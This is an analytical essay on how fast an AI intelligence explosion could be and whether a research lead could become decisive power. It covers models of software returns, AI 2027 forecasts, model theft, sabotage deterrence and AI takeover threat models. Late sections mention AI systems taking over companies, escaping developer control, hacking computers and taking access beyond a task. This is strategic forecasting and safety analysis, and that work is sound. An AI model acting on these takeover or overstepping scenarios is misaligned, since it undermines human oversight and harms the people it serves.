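Christiano made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He thought people disagreed mainly about the years before superintelligent AI, and much less about what would happen once it existed. He argued that an AI able to transform the world would have a slightly worse predecessor, which would already be useful enough to change much of the economy. His test for a gradual takeoff, which AI Impacts quotes in full, requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and to double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

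*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows that a takeoff can pass this test and still be very quick. Suppose human output is 1, AI can replace human workers perfectly, and AI output triples every year. When AI produces about 1% of what people do, total output is about 1. Four years later, AI produces as much as people do, and total output is 2. With a little human growth added, the economy has doubled over those four years. A year later total output is 4, which is the first doubling within one year. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling came first, but AI has gone from 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

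The test also limits only the run-up to a one-year doubling of world output. If output doubles every fifteen years now, a one-year doubling would be 15 times as fast, and a one-day lead in everything would be worth about two weeks at today's pace. The test allows a much larger factor afterwards.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay almost line by line in November 2021. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world *sooner*. Yudkowsky objected that this holds only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios. He argued that it would arrive earlier if a modest increase in scale were enough to produce it. He expected life to look fairly normal until shortly before the end. Christiano suggested comparing forecasts about ordinary events, but they had already spent a long time looking for a disagreement about anything that would happen before then.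 The dispute is hard to settle because several years of smooth progress would fit both views.

### From effort to software

Tom Davidson published a model in 2023 that turned the gradual picture into equations. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The feedback works like this:

1. Developers increase effective compute by spending more money, using better chips and writing better software.
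2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people do.
3. AI then contributes to research on chips and software, and to the economic growth that pays for both, so effective compute rises faster.

Because the model includes partial automation, progress speeds up well before AI can do everything. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. A project one day behind would go through nearly all of that period at the same time as the leader.

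Chips slow this feedback loop because a new design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity, whereas a developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill therefore treat the software loop separately from the loops that run through chip design and chip production in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. For a one-day lead to be worth decades of progress, the gains would almost certainly have to come from software.

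Daniel Eth and Davidson studied that loop in 2025. They asked what happens if AI does all the research while the amount of computing power stays fixed. Let S be the level of software and E the total research effort so far. The *returns to software research*, r, is how many times S doubles for each doubling of E:

S = E^r

Software counts as twice as good if a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same computers, or if it gains something equally useful. So once AI does the research, effort arrives at a rate proportional to S:

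dE/dt = a × S

Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of S = a × r × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even though AI is still improving AI. A positive feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Money in a savings account, for example, earns interest on its interest but grows at a constant rate. For this reason, *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, the research group that Davidson works with, begins with the general conditions for acceleration.

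The returns also determine q, the work each doubling takes relative to the one before. In this model, q equals 2^(1/r).

| Returns (r) | Work per doubling, relative to the one before (q) | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | halves it |
| 1 | 2 | leaves it unchanged |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | raises it by 12% |
| 2 | 1.4 | raises it by 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | raises it by 59% |

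Yudkowsky's 1996 series had q = 1, which would require infinite returns. Hanson reasonably objected that Yudkowsky needed an argument for this, and by 2025 researchers were at least estimating the number.

### Six steps to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, had made an estimate for image-recognition software. Davidson and Houlden started with that estimate and adjusted it for factors missing from the data.

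| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| In image recognition, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Models improve after their main training too, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, and these would not | 3 |
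| They also had ever larger hardware, which made new kinds of algorithm possible | 1.7 |
| Returns will probably have fallen by 2030 as researchers use up the easier improvements | 1.2 |

The second step matters most. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If each counted as only one, the same adjustments would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down after full automation. The median of 1.2 is therefore more a combination of guesses that partly cancel than a measurement.

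Other estimates of r are higher. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2. AI 2027's supplement works through two cases, with r at about 2.3 and about 4, because its forecasters give more weight to jumps in the quality of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden's range gives about a 60% chance that r is above 1 when full automation arrives.

### How many doublings for a day to be worth ten years

The formula can also test the one-day claim, although the calculation that follows is not in these papers. One day is worth ten years at a factor of 3,650, which is about 11.8 doublings of speed. Each doubling of software provides 1 − 1/r of a doubling of speed, so the number of software doublings needed is

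11.8 / (1 − 1/r)

This gives 71 doublings at r = 1.2, 24 at r = 2 and 18 at r = 3. At r = 1 or below, no number of doublings is enough.

Fewer are needed if full automation brings an immediate jump in speed, which it probably would. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as a system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32.

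In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, labour and computing power contribute equally to research, so thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace of research by a factor of the square root of 30, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers raises it by a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work. Together, the two changes make research about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to factors of 10, 21 and 28, depending on how the questions were asked. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

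The same duplication slows progress after the jump. Doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the pace of software progress. The model captures this with a parameter, p, which is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel labour doubles. Its median is 0.3, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by only 2^(0.3 × (1 − 1/r)), and reaching a given speed takes more than three times as many doublings as if p were 1.

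| Returns (r) | Doublings to reach 3,650 | After a first jump of 8 | After a first jump of 8, with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 71 | 53 | 177 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 59 |
| 3 | 18 | 13 | 44 |

These figures are for software alone. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. If computing power stays fixed, software has to improve 7,300 times as fast for AI as a whole to improve 3,650 times as fast. That extra doubling of speed requires six more doublings of software in the first column at r = 1.2, or two at r = 2.

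### The room left for better software

Software can't improve forever, since no algorithm will make a pocket calculator as capable as a human expert. To estimate how far away the limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI with the human brain. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10²⁸ basic calculations, and that a person's brain does about 10²⁴ while the person grows up and learns a profession. If so, training could become 10,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. They allow for a gain between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

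Davidson and Houlden then list ways to do better than a brain. People may live too briefly to learn all that a brain could, and removing that limit might give a gain of 10 to 100,000 times. People also spend only part of the day on relevant study, and their teaching materials could be better. Brain cells send signals slowly and adjust their connections using only local information. Multiplying the high guesses gives 14 orders of magnitude, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. They estimate a total gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from full automation to the limit. Effective compute has lately risen about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress.

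It would be much more than anyone has seen so far. The largest documented gain they mention is a hundredfold increase, over three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

Software can improve by another 20 to 53 doublings of training efficiency before it reaches the limit, or about twice as many doublings in the units of the last table. At r = 1.2, the 177 doublings in that table's last column exceed that limit. At r = 2 or 3, the doublings might fit if r stayed constant, but in the model r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

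The limit also restricts how large a lead can be, since a leader can't be ahead by more than the progress that remains. If only 6 to 16 years' worth remains, no lead in software can be worth 20 years, however fast the research runs. For a one-day lead to be worth even ten years, the leader would have to gain ten orders of magnitude within a day, and at least that many would have to remain.

With every input at its median, the model falls far short of that. After the first jump, acceleration raises the speed by less than a third before the limit starts to slow research down. Software progress peaks at about ten times its old pace and overall AI progress at about five times, so a one-day lead is worth at most about five days of progress at the old pace.

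With every input at its most favourable value, the same equations make a one-day lead worth more than ten years. The first doubling of software takes nearly three days and the whole climb about a week and a half, with most of the climb happening within one day near the end. This result depends little on the size of the first jump, but it requires the returns, the room left and p all to be near the top of their ranges at once, which is unlikely if they vary independently.

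Those ranges may be too narrow. In a comment on the online version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's authors accepted that the limit is much more uncertain than the simulations assume, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. If 40 orders of magnitude remained, the limit would no longer rule out a lead of decades, though progress would still have to be fast enough to produce one.

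### What the forecasts make a day worth

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, drawing the four inputs at random from their ranges each time. The table shows their rounded results and what they imply for leads, assuming the average speed holds throughout.

| Progress at the old pace | Time it takes | Chance | One day is worth | One month is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | about 60% | 3 days | 3 months |
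| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | about 40% | 9 days | 9 months |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | about 20% | 10 days | 10 months |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | about 10% | 30 days | 2½ years |

Even in the last row, a one-day lead is worth about a month of progress. Davidson and Houlden concluded that progress averaged over a year "won't be 30X faster" without a major change in how AI works. They hold computing power constant, so continued growth in it would add to these figures.

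Three years of progress is still a lot. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also describe what six years of progress might do, using estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company might start with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end up with 30 million much better ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. A rival a few months behind at that point would have good reason to worry, though a rival one day behind probably wouldn't.

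Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up, which he attributed to the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, falls between two of these rows. Davidson and Houlden would count his five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress as five years of total AI progress, because half of past AI progress came from computing power. One day at that speed therefore equals ten days of algorithmic progress at the earlier pace, or five days of total AI progress.

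In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar factor for technology in general. They argue that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work that AI can do grows more than 500 times faster than human cognitive work. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans, the total grows at nearly the AI rate. They therefore expect a century's progress within a decade, which would make a one-day lead across all technology worth somewhat more than ten days of progress at the earlier pace. They expect mathematics and computer science to move faster than drug development, which has to wait for trials, so a leader's advantage could vary widely between fields.

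### The stages in AI 2027

AI 2027's forecast comes closest to the one-day claim. It describes a company building four systems in turn: a superhuman coder; a superhuman researcher, which matches the company's best researcher but works 30 times as fast; a superintelligent researcher, which is far better than any human researcher; and a system that is far better than the best person at every cognitive task. The dates assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The forecasters published a revised model in December 2025.

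| Stage | Median date | Speed-up in software research | One day is worth, in software research | One day is worth, in all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 5 days | 2½ days |
| Superhuman researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 25 days | about 12 days |
| Superintelligent researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000 | 5½ years | 2¾ years |

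The last column halves the factors because they cover only software. In this forecast, a one-month lead at the final stage would be worth about 80 years, but a one-day lead would not be worth decades.

These factors also compare AI researchers with humans working on the same problems at the same date, not with the pace of earlier years. The forecasters expect human researchers to slow down as the problems get harder. They estimate that people alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman AI researcher to the superintelligent one, and 95 for the final step, with a range of 2.4 years to a million. A year of human research at that level might bring far less progress than a year did in 2024. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first eight months of this scenario contain about six years of progress at recent rates, an average factor of nine. By that estimate, a one-day lead over that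 period is worth nine days at recent rates. They put the chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median at about 20%.

The early factors come from breaking research into parts. A superhuman coder makes coding about a hundred times as fast, but experiments still take time to run, and people still decide what to test. The forecasters guessed how much a company could gain by concentrating its computers on the best project, running smaller experiments and catching bugs early. They multiplied these guesses to get 5.8, then rounded down to 5.

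The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, which they thought was too high. They preferred two methods based on surveys, which gave 26 and 24. One of these assumes that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast on the same computers, so each hour of thought has a thirtieth of the computing power. From informal polls, they estimated that researchers would then get 22% as much done per hour of thought, making the company about seven times as fast. They raised this factor to account for more and better researchers, and lowered it because the copies would lack variety.

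One of these polls had six respondents, and a survey on the value of better researchers had eight. The factors of 250 and 2,000 come from extrapolating differences between human researchers to systems far more capable than any of them. The forecasters say they relied on intuition because there was too little evidence to do anything else. The factor of 5 seems much more trustworthy than the factor of 2,000.

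A critical essay, Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, lists one set of four improvements that would multiply to a 2,500-fold speedup. AI researchers would choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and need a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. The essay calls any one of these a remarkable achievement. Together they would fit nearly seven years of research into a day, less than the decade in the title.

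### Good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad has argued that an intelligence explosion needs growth to continue despite strongly diminishing returns. One of his main examples is computer chips. Economists have estimated that doubling chip density at the usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If AI research gets harder in the same way, each generation of AI researchers would need much more effort to improve on the last.

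But r already accounts for diminishing returns, which prevent an explosion only if they push r below 1. An 18-fold increase in chip researchers is just over four doublings of effort. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so r was roughly 5. If chips had designed their own successors, and nothing else had slowed progress, it would have accelerated.

Thorstad's argument is stronger against the assumption that r stays constant. Davidson and Houlden lower their estimate partly because returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software. Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have produced much smaller gains in what machines can do. This matters for the doubling of r from 1.4 to 2.8, which assumes that more capable models are worth much more than extra copies. A reader who accepts this point should probably expect the loop to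 slow down, and should give a one-day lead very little value.

### Computing power, data and training time

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and automating research doesn't give a company any more computers to test them on. How much this matters depends on how far extra thought can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that it can to a fair degree, so that 100 times as much labour, from faster thinking, always makes research ten times as fast. If half of a project's time instead went on experiments that thought couldn't shorten, the limit Gwern described for human decisions would apply, and the 900-fold increase in labour could at most double the project's speed.

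Supporters of the first view point to the surveys. AI 2027's forecasters estimate that researchers at a leading company with a tenth of their computing power would still work 40% as fast, which suggests that people find ways to use less of it. Davidson and Houlden also describe a thought experiment about a laboratory with a thirtieth of the staff, each thinking a thirtieth as fast. If that laboratory would be much slower than today's, then labour matters a great deal at the current margin, and adding more may help. But adding labour may help less than losing it would hurt, because the extra researchers would have to share the same computing power.

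In 2025, Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour could replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, they found that it could do so quite easily, which would make a software explosion plausible. When they accounted for how large the most advanced experiments had become, they found that the two were complements, so that more of one was of little use without more of the other. That would make a software explosion very hard to achieve.

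Training data may also run short. Davidson and Houlden assume that each increase in effective compute will improve AI as much as it did in the past, but developers may have to start spending much of their computing power on producing good data. Davidson and Houlden reply that AI could also write better data than people do, and guess that better data might make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient.

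Training an AI to do research is difficult because good research is hard to tell from bad. A developer can train a coding system by running tests on its code, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was promising. AI 2027 gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 55% chance that it would need only new training tasks to become one. In the remaining 30%, it would first take a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, which AI 2027 estimated would take people about five years.

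Finally, new models take time to train. Davidson and Houlden account for this by assuming that training time must halve whenever software progress doubles in speed. A company can do this by using some of its efficiency gains to train equally good models faster, instead of training better ones in the same time. In their simulations, this assumption changed the chances of compressing three or ten years of progress into one by only a percentage point or two.

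The adjustment is small when progress speeds up tenfold, but not when it speeds up 3,650-fold. A training run that takes 90 days at the old pace would then have to finish in about 36 minutes. Cutting a run's computing power that much without making the model worse would use up nearly twelve doublings of training efficiency, or about three and a half of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains that may remain. Davidson and Houlden also suspect there is much less room to shrink a training run than to get better models from a run of the same size, because no model could learn enough below some minimum amount of computation. A leader that relied only on improvements made after the main training would need ten years' worth of them in a day.

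## 2019–2026: Whether a research lead becomes power over rivals

A lead of many years gives its holder power only if rivals can't stop the holder from using it. In a gradual takeoff, rivals seem likely to be able to, since many projects would advance together and could combine against the leader. In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, argued that even if the future resembled an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times as fast, as Christiano had described it, there was at least a 30% chance that one project could reach a decisive strategic advantage.

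### Thirty years ahead of everyone

He drew his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He thought that in a dogfight between planes designed thirty years apart, the newer ones would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany as it stood in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that at several points in the last three centuries, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of it take only 0.3 to 3 years, which is the calendar lead he arrived at.

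One reader objected that the German war machine of 1939 would soon have broken down in the world of 1910, because it depended on imports that world couldn't have supplied. A laboratory with weapon designs from thirty years ahead would have a similar problem, because it would have to build the weapons with today's suppliers.

Christiano's main objection was that a project needs computers, energy, data and other companies' private technology, and has to offer something in return. He expected projects that traded to advance much faster than those that kept everything in-house. Kokotajlo replied that investors often support unprofitable AI companies for years. But if the whole economy is growing very fast, last year's investors may soon be too poor to keep up. Another reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search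 engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Both seem possible, so the need to trade makes it harder to keep technology private but doesn't rule it out.

### Hoarded ideas and calendar time

A few months later Kokotajlo found a different mistake, which he said none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that "my original argument was wrong". He had measured the lead in ideas that only the leader had, then treated it as a lead in time.

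Suppose the leader has 30 private ideas and everyone finds ten new ones a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If everyone starts finding 100 a year, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. When nobody shares anything, the lead doesn't shrink this way, because the leader's private ideas multiply as fast as everything else. But Kokotajlo thought a leader might find only 10% of its new ideas itself and get the other 90% from public discoveries that help its rivals just as much.

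A small extension of the lead formula shows how much this matters. Let the leader start L years ahead, let progress become s times as fast for everyone, and let f be the share of new progress that the leader keeps private. If the rival finds the private part for itself L years later, then

progress lead = L × (1 + f × (s − 1))

For a leader that starts one year ahead, this gives:

| Share of new progress kept private | Lead at 10 times the old pace | Lead at 100 times the old pace |
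|---|---|---|
| All | 10 years | 100 years |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 11 years |
| None | 1 year | 1 year |

In the bottom row, the leader's advantage in progress never grows, while its calendar lead shrinks from a year to five weeks or four days. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

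He still believed that a thirty-year lead would be enough, and that one company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. According to the table, that company would need a speed-up closer to 100 than to 10. He also said he was somewhat confused, because his model suggests that dominance is difficult, yet history contains many sudden conquests.

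Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight a government because it could gain control of one through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's own AI had taken over the company first.

### From a modest lead to a decisive one

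Chan and colleagues returned to the idea in September 2026, with more emphasis on speed. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. An intelligence explosion could give someone that ability before other institutions had time to respond. Someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. Later, a leader who had automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to take or keep power.

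Their estimate of the speed comes from a model close to Eth and Davidson's. If A is the quality of AI software and AI does all the research, then

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here λ is how strongly the pace responds to extra labour, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31%. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the second takes about three and a half and the third just over two and a half. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth at the original pace takes about five weeks. A one-month lead is then worth about eight months at the original pace, rather than ten, because progress was slower when that month began.

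The λ of 1.40 is somewhat doubtful. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden's median for λ was 0.3. With that value and the same returns to research, the tenfold increase would take about 40 doublings and six years. A leader's rivals might therefore have a year and a half or six years to react, depending on λ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

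Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. In two of the three research areas, the 90% range for the returns to research includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. They also mention two biases that Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for. Fast-growing computing power may make the returns look too high, and missing data on improvements after the main training may make them look too low. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question here.

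A fast explosion also would not necessarily give anyone dominance. AI might become superhuman at hacking or mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, rivals might acquire the same abilities, and some advances might help defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues mention all of these possibilities, and claim only that a modest lead could become decisive.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters think that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. By the lead formula, this is true only of the progress lead, and only while research is accelerating and little of it leaks out.

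### Weapons, factories and adoption

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether being first is enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. People who think the first country past some threshold will win everything often overlook this difference.

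Before attacking a nuclear-armed rival, a country has to be confident that it can stop nearly all of the rival's missiles. If the rival has 300 warheads, a defence that stops 99% of them still lets three through. AI might help by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by disabling the systems that command them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take that possibility seriously, but they see it mainly as a source of danger. A country that suspected its rival of having such abilities might put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, and a false alarm could then start a war that neither side wanted.

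They also describe a view based on a study of earlier general-purpose technologies. The study found that military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, the calendar lead matters more than the progress lead. If both sides can build 100,000 drones a month and the leader starts building a new type three months before its rival, it will have 300,000 more of them. If it starts one day earlier, it will have about 3,300 more, whether it made one day or ten years of research progress in that day. The leader could keep switching to better designs, but then it would have few of each.

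Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI would speed up the factories too. Aschenbrenner, for instance, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That could eventually work, but ordinary factories would have to build the first robot factories, and a rival could respond in the meantime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and have good reasons for caution where mistakes are dangerous. This is a strong objection to the idea that a research lead would quickly make a whole country richer or better armed, but it is weaker against uses that require few people to change how they work. For example, a small team could attack a rival's computer networks without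 waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

### When a rival steals the model

The rival can also catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it, partly because a follower can train its own model on a leading model's answers. The rival can also steal the leading model outright. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means that a company could withstand attacks by the best-resourced states. Getting to level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

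To see what a theft would do to a lead, take an explosion that lasts one year and follows the same curve as in Chan and colleagues, only a little faster. After t months, the leader's speed-up factor is

1 / (1 − 0.075t)

Research moves at the old pace at the start, 1.8 times that pace after six months and 10 times after twelve. Over the year, this adds up to 31 months of progress at the old pace, seven and a half of them made in the last month.

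The rival follows the same path three months behind. At the halfway point, this lag equals about four and a half months of progress. The rival then copies the leader's model, takes a month to get it running and put it to work on research, and is one month behind from then on. The table shows the leader's progress lead at the end of the year, and the results for a rival that moves along the curve half as fast once its own explosion has begun, perhaps because it has fewer computers.

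| What the rival does | Lead over an equally fast rival | Lead over a rival half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 16 months | 25 months |
| Steals the model in month 6 and needs a month to use it | 7½ months | 17 months |
| Steals the model in month 6 and uses it at once | None | 16 months |

The theft removes two thirds of an equally fast rival's delay but only about half of the final progress lead, because progress is fastest in the month that remains. The date of the theft makes no difference to this rival. If it stole the model in month 11 and had it working in month 12, it would also end up seven and a half months behind. The slower rival does much better by waiting, because a theft in month 11 would leave it seven and a half months behind instead of 17. A leader would therefore make a serious mistake if it protected its early models and then relaxed security.

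A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the computers to run it on. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In tests on research tasks of up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. A thief with a tenth of the computing power would have two million. If research depends mostly on how many AI researchers and experiments a company can run, stealing the weights would let the thief catch up only briefly.

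### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed basing a stable peace on this threat. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would first sabotage the project covertly, then openly launch cyberattacks on it, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Every state would expect this response, so none would try to build superintelligence.

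Nuclear deterrence works partly because a state can retaliate after it is attacked. A threat against an AI project has to be carried out before the project succeeds, so faster research leaves less time to act. In the year-long explosion above, the leader makes half of its progress in the last three months. If a rival needs three months to discover what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out, it has to begin when the leader is only halfway there. The rival may not notice anything unusual by then, because companies first use their new systems internally, and Chan and colleagues warn that research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing.

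Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but might not last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so dangerous projects would eventually need only smaller data centres that are easier to hide. AI might also make the leading projects so hard to hack that only missiles could threaten them. A state could then bomb a building it wrongly suspected and start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent. Deterrence could still gain time, though, and even an unreliable threat of sabotage makes an uninterrupted year of explosive progress less likely.

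These doubts about dominance are part of their larger argument that countries shouldn't race. They score each combination of choices for one country and stress that the order of the scores matters more than their size.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

They lowered the score for racing alone from 4 to reflect the chance that winning brings no decisive advantage. But racing still never scores worse than holding back in this table, and it scores better if the rival races. The argument for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that restraint by one side makes restraint by the other more likely. If the scores are taken literally and a rival has a 20% chance of holding back when the country races, restraint is the better choice only if it raises that chance above about 47%. They think agreements that each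 side can verify would help, and that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was yet in an all-out race.

### How far ahead the leaders are now

Supporters of the dominance doctrine have made at least one testable prediction. In a pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, but so far different companies have kept taking the lead.

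Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times up to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A May 2026 analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI also reported that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind.

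| Gap | Calendar lead | Worth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top of the index | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| Best closed model to best open-weight model | 4 months | 3⅓ years |
| United States to China, on average | 7 months | nearly 6 years |
| Frontier to a home computer | up to 1 year | up to 10 years |

The last column assumes that research ran ten times faster throughout the gap and that rivals copied nothing. These are large leads, particularly between countries, but they come from gaps of weeks or months rather than a day.

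The seven-week figure is also only a rough measure of a company's lead. It is based on how long each model stays on top, so a company that replaces its own leading model can lead for longer than seven weeks. Some of the changes at the top may also be noise. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than two points in seven weeks. For several of the models involved, the 90% range of the score is three to five points wide, or ten to 19 weeks of progress, so it's often unclear which model was ahead.

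All these comparisons also concern models that outsiders can test. The gap between what companies have internally is

gap between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

If a rival releases its model seven weeks after the leader, but the leader had already used its model internally for four months and the rival for only one, the true lead is about 20 weeks. If the rival was more cautious and held its model back longer, the public figures exaggerate the lead or even point to the wrong leader. There isn't enough public information to say which is more common. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has reported on progress inside Anthropic, but Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* points out that the report uses Anthropic's own capability index and data that aren't public. The report therefore can't show how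 far Anthropic is from its rivals.

### Who would hold the advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that a country could dominate the world through AI. The faster a country advances its research, the more likely it is to lose control of the AI systems doing that research. A government that can't control its AI has no decisive advantage, however capable the AI is. This is a good argument against racing, but the AI itself might then have the advantage.

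An AI takeover also wouldn't require one laboratory to be far ahead of the others. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), whose gradual picture Kokotajlo had borrowed, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He lists hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons among the advantages AI systems might have over people. His scenario depends on the gap between AI systems and humans, which could become very large while the leading companies stayed within weeks of each other.

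For the same reason, theft of the leading model protects people only against domination by other people, not by the AI. If a rival steals the model, neither laboratory can easily dominate the other, but both then run copies of the same system. If that system has goals its builders didn't intend, the stolen copy probably has them too.

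## 2025–2026: What AI agents have done when given room to act

Developers now let AI agents work for hours or days with little supervision, so researchers can watch what these systems do instead of only arguing about what they would do. The incidents are easy to misread, though. An agent that breaks into a computer on a criminal's orders needn't have any aims of its own, and one that does it to get a better mark on a test may have no aim that lasts beyond the test. Three questions help sort the cases:

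1. Did someone assign the goal, or did the system have one that nobody gave it?
2. Did it take access or resources beyond the task?
3. Did it carry on after someone told it to stop?

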